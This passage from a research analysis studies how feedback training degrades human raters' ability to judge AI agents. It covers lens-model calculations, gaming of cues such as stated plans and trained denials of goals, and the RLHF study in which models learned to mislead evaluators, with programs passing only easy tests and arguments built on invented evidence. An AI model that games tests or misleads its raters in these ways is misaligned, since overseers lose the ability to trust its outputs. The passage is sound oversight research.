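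In the third row, approval is unrelated to goal-directedness. Selection leaves the covariance between plans and goal-directedness at 0.50 but removes some of the variation in plans that is unrelated to goal-directedness, so the correlation rises. Researchers therefore can't conclude that a cue has become less informative just because raters like it and it has increased. They also need to know how approval relates to the criterion.

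Reweighting and selection differ only in how they affect the spread of approval. Normally distributed scores keep their spread under reweighting, so k is zero and the formula leaves the covariance unchanged. When approval is a simple thumbs up or thumbs down, reweighting changes the spread. Training that raises the share of approved outputs from 50 to 90 percent removes 64 percent of the variance. If the share rises from 10 to 50 percent instead, the variance nearly triples and k is −1.78. With the correlations in the table's first row, this would raise the validity of plans to 0.70. Reweighting could therefore make a cue more informative while few outputs are approved, and less informative once most are.

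Choi and colleagues treat best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs, as outside the range of small divergences that PACE covers. If no scores are tied, the divergence is about 0.19 even for N = 2, nearly twice the largest value in their main tests. They also point out that best-of-N selects outputs by rank rather than raw score, so two procedures with the same divergence can produce different gains.

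### Producing the cue in new ways

Reweighting and selection only change how often each approval score occurs, so they leave the relation between plans and goal-directedness unchanged among outputs with the same score. Actual training can change that relation because it adjusts a network's parameters, and what the network learns on one task carries over to others. A system rewarded for planned answers may learn to open every answer with a plan, including on tasks where it never used to plan and where its later steps don't follow the plan.

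Let u be the amount of the cue that training adds to a transcript, so that the observed cue is x + u. If the addition is unrelated to the original cue and to goal-directedness, a validity of 0.50 becomes

0.50 / √(1 + Var(u))

with the original cue in standard units. It falls to 0.35 when the added plans vary as much as the original ones did, and to 0.25 when their variance is three times as large. But if training adds exactly two plans to every transcript, Var(u) is zero and the validity stays at 0.50. Damage comes from uneven additions. (A cue that is simply present or absent behaves differently, since adding a plan to every transcript leaves no variation for anyone to use.)

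Economists have studied the same problem in people. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model someone who generates data and a designer who makes a decision based on it, such as the owner of a website and a search engine. The owner has a natural action, η, which is what the site would look like if rankings didn't depend on it, and a gaming ability, γ, which is how readily the owner changes the site to improve its ranking. The search engine observes only

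x = η + p·γ

where p is the pressure, which grows with the stakes and with how strongly the ranking depends on x. If the two traits are uncorrelated and equally varied, the correlation between x and η is 1/√(1 + p²). It is 1 with no pressure, 0.71 when p = 1 and 0.45 when p = 2. If all owners had the same gaming ability, x would still reveal η perfectly, just as adding two plans to every transcript does no harm.

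For the repair agent, the natural action is the planning it would write down anyway, and gaming ability is how much a given amount of training adds to that. Training can add planning without the agent intending to deceive anyone. Software repair may resemble the tasks used in training, so that the agent writes more plans when repairing software but no more than before when organizing a trip. Someone comparing the two kinds of transcript would then partly be measuring which tasks the developers had trained on.

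The abstract of *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes two further consequences. First, as the incentive to take higher actions grows, the actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. A system's plans could therefore become a good sign of how thoroughly it has absorbed its raters' tastes but a poor sign of how hard it pursues the user's task. Second, showing people's actions to additional observers can leave existing observers less well informed. In feedback training, the additional observers are the people who give approval scores, and those who later judge agency may be less well informed as a result.

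This also makes a remedy harder to apply. Frankel and Kartik show that a designer who wants accurate decisions should give the data less weight than seems best. In one example, a designer who keeps re-estimating the best weight settles at 0.68, but would make more accurate decisions by committing to 0.59, because the lower weight discourages gaming. A search engine has a reason to make that commitment, but approval raters mostly don't, since they want good answers and lose nothing when plans stop revealing goal-directedness.

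*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar process with web documents in six domains, including retail, news and debate. One language model ranked the documents, and a statistical model identified the five features, out of 25, that best distinguished the top-ranked ones. A second language model then rewrote some of the other documents to match those features while preserving their factual claims, and a third judged quality. After 20 rounds, the rank correlation between quality and resemblance to the top-ranked profile had fallen in all six domains, by between 0.018 and 0.107.

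Rewriting alone doesn't seem to explain the decline. When the researchers targeted randomly chosen features in three of the domains, the correlation changed by +0.001, +0.014 and −0.036, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 for the same domains in the main simulation. Average quality stayed about the same in several domains and rose in retail, so the features became less informative without the documents necessarily getting worse. But the declines were small, and the correlations were still positive at the end. The winning profile also changed from round to round, so the later correlations are partly about different features. The simulation changed the documents and kept the ranking model fixed, whereas feedback training changes the system that writes.

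Maier and colleagues expect much worse under strong optimization. They argue that, by default, the proxy and the developer's aim would plausibly become negatively correlated, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Their argument rests on mathematical results about objectives in general and includes no measurements of cues. The formulas suggest that whether strong training ruins a cue depends on how unevenly training adds the cue and on whether goal-directedness changes as well.

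### When the system becomes more goal-directed

Training that makes a system write more plans may also make it plan better. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, give the example of an exam that leads students to study and so learn the material. Frankel and Kartik deliberately leave this possibility out and treat all effort to raise the measured values as gaming. It would be a mistake to leave it out for AI agents, because people often approve of work that an agent has pursued to the end.

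Under gentle reweighting, the average of each cue and of the criterion shifts in proportion to its covariance with approval. Suppose that plans correlate 0.6 with approval, goal-directedness 0.3, and new attempts not at all. At a divergence of 0.10, plans rise by 0.27 standard deviations. The rater from the worked example, whose raw weight for plans is 0.5, then gives ratings that are 0.13 higher on average. Goal-directedness also rises by 0.13, so the higher ratings are correct. If goal-directedness were unrelated to approval, the same increase in ratings would be entirely mean bias. The raters' scores alone aren't enough to tell these two cases apart.

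The effect on the cue's validity depends on how evenly the system improves across transcripts. If every transcript gains the same amount of planning and the same amount of goal-directedness, both averages rise but the correlation does not change. If some transcripts gain more than others, and the gains in planning and goal-directedness are correlated, the correlation can rise. Adding a shared gain with a variance of 0.5 to both would raise a validity of 0.50 to 0.67. Adding a gain with the same variance to the plans alone would lower it from 0.50 to 0.41.

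Cue validities may also fall, without any cue becoming misleading, if training makes nearly every transcript almost completely goal-directed. The criterion then varies little, which leaves little for any cue to predict. The remaining differences may be mostly measurement error, which is another reason to estimate the criterion's reliability separately after training.

Whether training produces real improvement or imitation depends partly on what raters can check. *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024) includes a model of applicants who can either improve or fake the feature used to judge them, and who are rejected if caught faking. If faking is never detected, only applicants who start fairly close to the acceptance threshold fake, and if the probability of detection is high enough, no one does.

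Rewards can have a similar effect on a trained system, although it doesn't weigh up this choice as an applicant would. If approval raters check whether the agent's steps followed its plan and give low scores when they didn't, only plans that guide the work will keep their advantage. Raters who only skim the opening paragraph will reward both kinds of plan equally. Mao and colleagues' participants seemed to miss the quality of a translation when the text was difficult, so even conscientious raters may miss an empty plan for a complicated repair.

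### Which cues should resist

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) suggests that a cue will survive if people would lose more by faking it than they would gain. Its example is the number of books in a household, which predicts how well a child does at school. If schools used that number for admissions, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game in which a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, then changes his features if he would gain more from acceptance than he would lose by changing them. Jury scores a point when the rule gives the right answer for Contestant's original features.

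Hardt and colleagues can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when costs are separable, which roughly means that each state has a cost that doesn't depend on how one reached it. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes this assumption because it implies that, between any two sets of features, moving in at least one direction costs nothing. That seems unrealistic for an AI agent, because making its steps follow a plan takes work, and an agent that relies on writing out its plans may also do worse if training removes them. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable (NP-hard).

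Feedback training penalizes a system for moving away from its starting point. In the exact solution of the objective, training multiplies the odds that an output contains a cue by exp(t·a), where a is the advantage in approval that the cue brings. If t·a = 3, a cue that occurred in 20 percent of outputs will occur in 83 percent after training, but one that occurred in 1 of 10,000 will occur in only about 1 of 500. This derivation, which assumes that a cue's advantage is fixed, suggests that cues the starting model almost never produces, such as a correct repair of a fault it can rarely diagnose, will spread much more slowly than a familiar phrase.

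Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard different cues are to fake in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them for changing particular habits, or for using the phone as a high earner or an intelligent person would. Participants found outgoing calls and texts easier to change than incoming ones, and texts easier to change than calls, which are more expensive. Simple measures such as the average length of a call were easier to change than complex ones such as how much the length varied.

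When participants learned how the decision rule worked, standard methods lost 23 percent of their predictive performance on average, while a method that accounted for how hard each feature was to manipulate lost about 8 percent. In simulations, manipulation could even improve predictions if the people a rule was meant to identify could manipulate the feature more easily than others. Training could likewise make plans a more useful cue if it adds them most readily to systems that already plan well.

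The analogy with transcripts is loose, but it gives reasonable predictions. A stated plan is like an outgoing text because the agent produces it alone and with almost no effort. An error message or a test result is more like an incoming call, since it depends on something outside the agent. How well a plan matches the steps that follow is a complex measure because it involves the whole transcript.

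| Cue | What it takes to add it without the usual behaviour | Expected resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference or intention | A few words | Low |
| Stated plan | A few sentences | Low |
| Number of new attempts | Extra steps, though repeating one command is enough | Moderate |
| Change of method after a failure | A second method that suits the error | Fairly high |
| Later steps that carry out the plan | Consistency across the transcript | Fairly high |
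| Passing a test that the agent can't edit | Doing the task | High |

A cue can resist faking without being valid. A test result is hard to fake, but it reflects ability as well as effort, and it may be so close to the criterion that using it as a cue would be circular. The best cues are probably changes of method and agreement between the agent's plans and its steps, which are hard to fake and still give some evidence of how the agent pursues its task.

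The same reasoning applies when training reduces cues. Statements of preference are as easy to remove as to add. But Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer who can't delete a link to harmful software without defeating the purpose of the message. Similarly, if approval depends on a working program, training can't easily stop an agent from retrying after a failure, because the agent would then leave more programs broken and lose approval.

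The direction of training also determines which mistakes to expect. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that faking harms the judge only when the true answer is negative, since someone who deserves acceptance and games the rule to get it is still classified correctly. In a yes-or-no judgment, plans added by training will therefore mislead people only about systems without goals. If a system is instead trained to deny having goals, the denials will mislead people only about systems that do pursue goals, which are the ones a safety team most needs to find.

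## Which terms of the equation change

Suppose feedback training has taught the repair agent to state plans whether or not its later steps follow them. The rater from the worked example scores the trained agent's transcripts the same way as before. Applying the lens model equation to the changed cues shows which terms change when only the agent has changed.

Holding the rater fixed is fairly realistic, at least at first, because nobody tells the rater how well plans now predict goal-directedness. In the learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, judges improved more when researchers told them how the cues related to the criterion. Giving judges the right answer after each case had no clear benefit, and neither did showing them their own weights. Raters of AI transcripts seldom get even the right answers. Kane and Broomell point out in *Applications of the bias-variance decomposition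 to human forecasting* that the lens model treats a forecaster's beliefs as fixed parameters to be estimated. Here the rater's beliefs are fixed, but G and R_s still change.

### The worked example after training

The rater's raw weights are 0.4 for attempts and 0.5 for plans, the noise in the ratings has a variance of 0.30, and C is zero. Before training, the ecological validity was 0.6 for attempts and 0.5 for plans, the correlation between the two cues was 0.3, and achievement was 0.538.

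In case A, the validity of plans falls to 0.1, while their standard deviation stays the same. Most of the variation in plans now has nothing to do with goal-directedness or with attempts, so the correlation between the cues shrinks in the same proportion, from 0.3 to 0.06. Attempts keep their validity of 0.6. The criterion's weights become

β_e1 = (0.6 − 0.06 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.06²) = 0.596

β_e2 = (0.1 − 0.06 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.06²) = 0.064

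and environmental predictability is

R_e = √(0.596 × 0.6 + 0.064 × 0.1) = √0.364 = 0.603

Attempts alone would give 0.600, so plans now add almost nothing.

On the rater's side, the cues produce a variance of

0.4² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.06 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.434

Adding the noise gives a total of 0.734, so R_s = √(0.434/0.734) = 0.769. The covariance between ratings and criterion is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.29. Then

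G = 0.29 / (0.603 × √0.434) = 0.730

r_a = 0.730 × 0.603 × 0.769 = 0.338

In case B, plans lose the same amount of validity, but nearly every output now states a plan, so the standard deviation of plans across transcripts is half what it was. The rater still gives the same credit for each plan, but a transcript one standard deviation above average has half as many extra plans as before, so the rater gives it 0.25 extra instead of 0.5.

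R_e is still 0.603, because correlations do not depend on a cue's spread. The cues now produce a variance of

0.4² + 0.25² + 2 × 0.06 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2345

The total is 0.5345, and R_s = √(0.2345/0.5345) = 0.662. The covariance with the criterion is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.265. Then

G = 0.265 / (0.603 × √0.2345) = 0.907

r_a = 0.907 × 0.603 × 0.662 = 0.362

| | Validity of plans | Spread of plans | R_e | G | R_s | r_a |
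|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 1 | 0.687 | 0.979 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| Case A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.603 | 0.730 | 0.769 | 0.338 |
| Case B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.603 | 0.907 | 0.662 | 0.362 |

### Poor matching or inconsistency

Achievement falls by about a third in both cases. Because the three terms multiply, their logarithms add, so we can calculate each term's share of the fall from the change in its logarithm.

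| | R_e | G | R_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| Case B | 33% | 19% | 48% |

The loss of validity appears mostly as poor matching in case A. In case B, inconsistency accounts for the largest share.

Researchers often treat these two terms as facts about the judge. Kaufmann and colleagues' meta-analysis describes R_s as reliability and defines G as a knowledge index. In *Error Parsing*, Hall and Oppenheimer (2015) call G linear knowledge and R_s control. Someone who took these names literally would conclude that in case A the raters no longer knew which cues to trust, and that in case B they had become careless. Both conclusions would be wrong because the raters did not change.

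G differs between the cases because it compares weights after adjusting them for each cue's spread. The ideal weights now favour attempts over plans by about 9 to 1. The rater's adjusted weights are 0.8 to 1 in case A and 1.6 to 1 in case B. The rater still gives plans far too much weight in case B, but plans hardly vary there, so this error can do little to put transcripts in the wrong order.

The smaller spread instead lowers R_s, because noise makes up 56 percent of the variance in the ratings in case B, compared with 36 percent before training.

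Halving the spread of plans without changing any validity or the correlation between the cues would raise G slightly, to 0.999, but lower R_s to 0.696 and achievement to 0.478. Training might instead add plans on some kinds of task but not others, which could double the spread. If the validity also fell as in case A, R_s would rise to 0.895 and G would drop to 0.513. The rater would then look more reliable than before training but much less knowledgeable.

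A repeat test can mislead in the same way. If the rater scored every transcript twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be 0.64 before training and 0.44 in case B, even though the rater's noise hasn't changed. The average squared difference between the two scores would be 0.60 both times, which makes it a better indicator of that noise.

In one sense, the rater in case A does lack knowledge, because the rater doesn't know that plans have become a poor sign of goal-directedness. But the rater's belief that plans are a good sign was roughly right before the AI was trained, and it became wrong without the rater changing. The rater would benefit from being told the new validities, but not from being trained to pay closer attention to plans.

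Averaging the scores of many raters with the same weights removes most of the noise, and so does replacing a rater with a formula. In case B, this could raise achievement from 0.362 to as much as 0.547, so someone who mistakenly blamed careless raters would still choose a useful remedy. In case A, the same step would raise achievement only from 0.338 to 0.440.

Karelaia and Hogarth's data suggest that task differences can be mistaken for differences between judges in real studies as well as in invented numbers. Experts had a lower average G than novices, 0.68 against 0.83, which could be taken to mean that they knew less about the cues. But the experts had worked on different tasks, where the cues predicted the criterion less well and C was larger. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for these two differences, expertise had no significant effect on G, and experts were more consistent than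 novices. Because the comparison is between studies, other differences may remain.

Hall and Oppenheimer show that the diagnosis can also depend on the units of error. They asked 109 people in the United States to predict how many runs baseball pitchers would allow in 25 games, and the values of 25 used cars. Participants made each set of predictions once with two cues and once with three. Hall and Oppenheimer then analysed the errors using both the correlations of the lens model, with error defined as 1 − r², and average absolute differences in runs or dollars.

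| Two-cue task | Measure | Error from weighting | Error from inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | Correlational | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Baseball | Runs | 1.48 | 0.66 |
| Used cars | Correlational | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Used cars | Dollars | 3,638 | 1,530 |

In both tasks, inconsistency accounted for more of the error when measured with correlations, and weighting accounted for more when measured with absolute differences. The results differ partly because the weighting error in dollars includes any overall tendency to guess too high or too low, which doesn't affect correlations. When participants received a third cue for the cars, their inconsistency fell from 0.38 to 0.28 on the correlational measure but more than doubled in dollars. That increase was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that participants became less consistent.

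Raters may also change in response to the system. In their introduction to the lens model, Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which judges' inconsistency depended on the uncertainty of the environment and the number of cues. A rater reading transcripts full of empty plans may well hesitate more and give noisier scores. R_s would then fall both because the plans vary less and because the rater has become less reliable, and the equation alone can't separate the two effects.

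### The average rating

Cases A and B leave out one obvious consequence of training, which is that the average number of plans goes up. Suppose it rises by 1.5 of the original standard deviations in case B, while goal-directedness stays where it was. The rater gives 0.5 for each standard deviation, so the average judgment rises by

0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75

No correlation changes, and r_a is still 0.362. The skill score from Murphy's formula, however, includes a penalty for mean bias. If the ratings were right on average before training, the score is now

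SS = 0.362² − (0.362 − 0.731)² − 0.75² = −0.567

where 0.731 is the standard deviation of the ratings. Before training the score was 0.150.

The mean squared error shows more clearly where the loss comes from. When C is zero, it is the sum of four parts: what the cues can't predict, the gap between the rater's formula and the best one, the rater's noise, and the square of the mean bias. (Hall and Oppenheimer use absolute differences, which don't add up in this way because errors of opposite sign can cancel.)

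| | Limits of the cues | Gap between formulas | Rater's noise | Mean bias, squared | Total | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.527 | 0.023 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.850 | 0.150 |
| Case A | 0.636 | 0.218 | 0.300 | 0 | 1.154 | −0.154 |
| Case B | 0.636 | 0.069 | 0.300 | 0 | 1.005 | −0.005 |
| Case B with more plans on average | 0.636 | 0.069 | 0.300 | 0.563 | 1.567 | −0.567 |

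Mean bias accounts for nearly four fifths of the increase in error from the first row to the last. The rater's noise is the same in every row, as it should be, although the drop in R_s made the rater look less consistent.

The gap between the formulas still doesn't show which one changed. Hall and Oppenheimer attribute weighting error almost entirely to poor knowledge of the subject, but in case A the gap grows almost tenfold because the criterion's formula moves away from the rater's, which stays the same.

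Suppose a safety team reviews every transcript rated at least one unit above the original average. If the ratings are normally distributed, the team would review 14 percent of transcripts before training and 37 percent in the last row, although the agent is no more goal-directed. A team that reviewed the top tenth of transcripts would review the same share in both cases.

Real ratings might rise by less than 0.75. A rater may stop giving extra credit after the second plan, in which case a regression would also find a smaller raw weight after training. A rater who compares each transcript with the others in the batch might not raise the average at all. Such comparisons would also hide a genuine rise in goal-directedness, so a stable average doesn't prove that the raters are right.

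Average ratings can still be badly wrong when people have little to anchor them. In Hall and Oppenheimer's correlational analysis of the baseball predictions, mean bias was the largest entry with both two cues (0.83) and three (0.67). Participants weren't required to know baseball and got no feedback, and many people judging an unfamiliar agent are in the same position.

### Signs the researcher did not code

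C has been zero so far, but it won't be if the rater responds to an informative sign that the researcher didn't code and the regression treats as noise.

Suppose the agent sometimes ends by confirming that it ran all the tests again. The rater gives 0.3 extra for each standard deviation of such confirmations, but the researcher has coded only attempts and plans. If confirmations are unrelated to both, they account for 0.09 of the rater's apparent noise variance of 0.30. Let them correlate at 0.2 with goal-directedness before training. The two residuals then have a covariance of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and

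C = 0.06 / (√0.527 × √0.30) = 0.151

With the original validities for attempts and plans, achievement is 0.604 instead of 0.538.

Training can destroy this link if approval raters reward confirmations without checking them. It can even reverse the link if the agent comes to write confirmations mainly when it stops early. If approval raters do check, training can create a link where there was none.

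| Correlation of confirmations with goal-directedness | C | r_a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.151 | 0.604 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.538 |
| −0.2 | −0.151 | 0.472 |

R_e, G and R_s are the same in all three rows. Kaufmann and colleagues' meta-analysis calls C an unmodeled knowledge component, and a researcher who read it that way would take a change in C to mean that the rater had lost or gained some intuition about agents. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.17 for expert judges and 0.03 for novices, so experts' accuracy may fall the most when training breaks a link that only they had noticed.

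C also has more influence when the coded cues get worse, because the product of the two square roots that multiply it rises from 0.437 before training to 0.510 in case A and 0.597 in case B. The meta-analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues left C out because it is usually small. Omitting it is risky for trained agents, since a modest C could account for a sizeable part of the remaining accuracy.

An uncoded sign can disturb the other estimates too:

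- **Average.** If confirmations become more common by one standard deviation, every rating rises by 0.3 on average. The regression has no cue to credit with this rise, so it puts it in the constant, and the rater appears to have become more lenient.
- **Consistency.** If every transcript comes to contain the same confirmation, the sign stops varying. The apparent noise falls from 0.30 to 0.21 and, with attempts and plans as before training, R_s rises from 0.799 to 0.846. The rater looks more reliable but has only lost a cue.
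- **Weights and matching.** If training adds plans and confirmations to the same transcripts, the regression credits plans with some of the effect of confirmations. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two in case A, and none between confirmations and attempts, the estimated raw weight for plans rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and G falls from 0.730 to 0.638.

Raw weights and noise are therefore safer descriptions of the rater than G and R_s only if the researcher has coded the cues that matter. *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy* reports that the usual estimate of G can be severely biased when a model omits cues or interactions, or gets a curved relationship wrong. It recommends estimating all the judges together in a hierarchical model, which recovered G more accurately in simulations. That should help with comparisons before and after training, but a better estimate of G won't show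 whether the rater or the system changed.

Stewart's *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* extends the equation to relations between judgment systems that do not share the same set of cues, so the two sides of the lens can depend on different ones. For transcripts, the hard part is finding out which unlisted cues raters respond to.

### Trained denials

Training can also lower judged agency. Suppose developers reward the agent for denying that it has goals, and the rater scores any transcript containing such a denial 0.8 lower. For simplicity, suppose also that denials are unrelated to goal-directedness and to the other two cues, attempts and plans, which training does not change.

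If p is the share of transcripts with a denial, the average penalty is 0.8p, and denials add 0.64·p(1 − p) to the variance of the ratings. The added variance is 0.030 at both 5 percent and 95 percent, because p(1 − p) is the same for both. The table assumes that the ratings were right on average at 5 percent and that goal-directedness never changed.

| Transcripts with a denial | Change in average rating | r_a | Skill score |
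|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.528 | 0.120 |
| 50% | −0.36 | 0.492 | −0.140 |
| 95% | −0.72 | 0.528 | −0.399 |
| 100% | −0.76 | 0.538 | −0.428 |

Achievement (r_a) is lowest halfway through training, when denials vary most across transcripts and most disrupt their ranking. It is highest when every transcript contains a denial, even though the ratings are then furthest from the true values. A researcher who reported only r_a would therefore conclude that the completed training had done no harm.

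The safety team from the earlier example would review 14 percent of transcripts when denials were rare and 3 percent when 95 percent of transcripts contained a denial. The transcripts it no longer reviewed would include many of the most goal-directed. If the researcher hadn't coded denials, the fall in the average rating would look as if the rater had become stricter or the agent less goal-directed.

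### What moves each term

| Term | Change in the system that moves it | Direction | What someone might mistake this for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_e | The coded cues become less or more informative about the criterion | Down or up | A change in how reliably the researcher measured the criterion |
| G | A cue the rater trusts loses validity | Usually down | Raters who no longer know which cues matter |
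| G | A misleading cue varies less, or the cues overlap more | Usually up | Raters who have learned better weights |
| R_s | The cues the rater relies on vary less | Down | Careless or tired raters |
| R_s | Those cues vary more, or an uncoded sign stops varying | Up | More careful raters |
| C | An uncoded sign loses or gains a link with the criterion | Down or up, and possibly below zero | Raters who have lost or gained intuition |
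| Mean bias | A cue becomes more or less common while goal-directedness stays the same | Up for plans, down for denials | A real change in goal-directedness, or more lenient or stricter raters |
| r_a | Any of the changes above except a shift in averages alone | Down or up | A change in the raters' skill, or, if r_a is stable, proof that the ratings are still right |

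## Evidence from trained models and from human deception

Most of the evidence on how feedback training affects human judgment concerns whether answers are correct, not how goal-directed a system is. Correctness is a firm criterion, so these studies can show whether achievement falls and whether ratings become too high on average, but not how much weight people give to a stated plan. Studies of what models write are more relevant to agency, but they mostly measure how common a cue is, without asking people to judge agency from it. Research on lie detection offers a full lens model analysis of cues that speakers partly control, but only for human speakers.

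### Judging correctness before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check work that language models produced before and after feedback training. In one task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). An answer counted as correct if it matched the choice of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the other task, from the APPS dataset, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

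The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and anything above 50 counted as approval.

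No rater saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from before or after training. The design therefore nearly holds the rater fixed while the system changes, as in the worked example.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's evaluations of earlier answers and arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on users' comparisons of two models' responses on the site Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who had relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program.

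| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The error rate is the share of all judgments that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that raters approved, counted only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

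Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the extra errors. Raters used the full three minutes per answer in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original ones (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71 percent of raters with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the general reward and 90 percent in programming. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

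### The results as achievement

An error rate is not a measure of achievement, because it also depends on how often the system is right and how often raters approve. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, a the share that raters approve and e the error rate. Errors are either correct outputs that raters reject or incorrect ones that they approve, so

e = c + a − 2·P(correct and approved)

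P(correct and approved) = (c + a − e)/2

Subtracting c·a gives the covariance between correctness and approval, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives achievement:

r_a = (c + a − 2ca − e) / (2·√(c(1 − c)·a(1 − a)))

If raters' approval were unrelated to correctness, their error rate would be c + a − 2ca. Achievement is therefore positive only if their actual error rate is lower.

For the reading task with the general reward, c was about 0.52 before training and 0.50 after. Because c is close to one half, the exact approval rate has little effect on achievement, which falls from about 0.18 to about 0.04 for any initial approval rate from 50 to 70 percent. Mean bias, the difference between approval and correctness, rises by 9.4 + 1.8 = 11.2 points.

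With the task-specific reward, if correctness also stayed near one half, achievement falls from about 0.14 to about −0.18, which is worse than chance. For programming, if 35 percent of programs were correct both times and raters initially approved between 35 and 50 percent, achievement falls from between 0.31 and 0.39 to between 0.09 and 0.19. These estimates use rounded figures, but the fall is large in all three cases.

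The false positive rate rises and the estimated correlation falls, so training did more than raise the average judgment. The higher false positive rate alone would not have established this, because raters who only became more lenient would approve more outputs, both right and wrong, and might distinguish the two as well as before.

Wen and colleagues also report some correlations directly for programming, where human judgments correlated 0.49 with correctness, 0.59 with passing the two easiest tests, and 0.63 with another person's judgments. The first figure, which is the lens model's measure of achievement, is higher than the estimates from the error rates, perhaps because it covers a different mix of programs or uses the finer confidence ratings.

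Raters agreed with each other much more than a shared ability to recognize correct programs would explain. If correctness were the only thing connecting two raters' judgments, they would correlate at 0.49² = 0.24. The actual correlation was 0.63, which suggests that raters also shared some cues unrelated to correctness, or shared blind spots. Averaging many raters would remove their individual noise but not these shared errors, so it could raise achievement only to 0.49/√0.63 = 0.62.

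### Which cues changed

Before training, passing a rater's own tests was an informative cue because incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test the rater wrote. After training, incorrect programs often passed all three to five of the rater's tests, although the model had never seen them. One such program passed four rater-written tests and completely convinced its rater, but passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests.

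Tests that an agent can't edit should be harder to fake than stated plans. These results suggest that how hard they are to fake depends on how thoroughly they cover the task. Training on two easy tests seems to have taught the model to satisfy easy tests in general, so passing became weaker evidence that a program was correct.

Other cues became less available. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made errors harder to find by reading. The programs also contained fewer of the familiar mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing.

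These observations come from raters' explanations, selected examples and two measures of program complexity. Without coded cues for every output, nobody can divide the fall in achievement among R_e, G, R_s and C. Some cues clearly became less informative, but raters may also have weighted the remaining ones badly.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than in the main experiment. On the reading task, the explanations remained unconvincing, so many raters chose "unsure". The rise in approval in the main experiment therefore depended on what training rewarded.

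The researchers also tried to use the model's internal activations to detect misleading outputs. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code after a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the models from this study. A method that detects a goal researchers have built into a system may therefore not detect behaviour that emerges from ordinary rewards.

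### The challenge to the reading experiment

Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, advised by Micah Carroll, set out to build on this work and found problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, but they argue that the experiment doesn't show how strong those incentives are in a standard training pipeline.

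During training on the reading task, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6 percent of the training examples and 86.4 percent of the validation examples. It answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it was probably competent to judge this, though nobody reports checking its judgments against those of human readers.

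The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's response, with none of the story. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text. An appendix to the original paper lists the training inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the answering model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so readers could hardly have discovered the problem from the list.

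When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, they also found that reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98 percent of the time. Even the published starting model chose B in 88.5 percent of cases. A model that always answers B is right whenever the correct answer happens to be B, so the style of its argument can't be a valid cue to correctness. Only comparing the argument with the passage will help, and three minutes is very little time for that.

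For the repaired experiment, they made three changes:

- Both the model and the reward model received the full story.
- Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, replaced Llama 2 7B.
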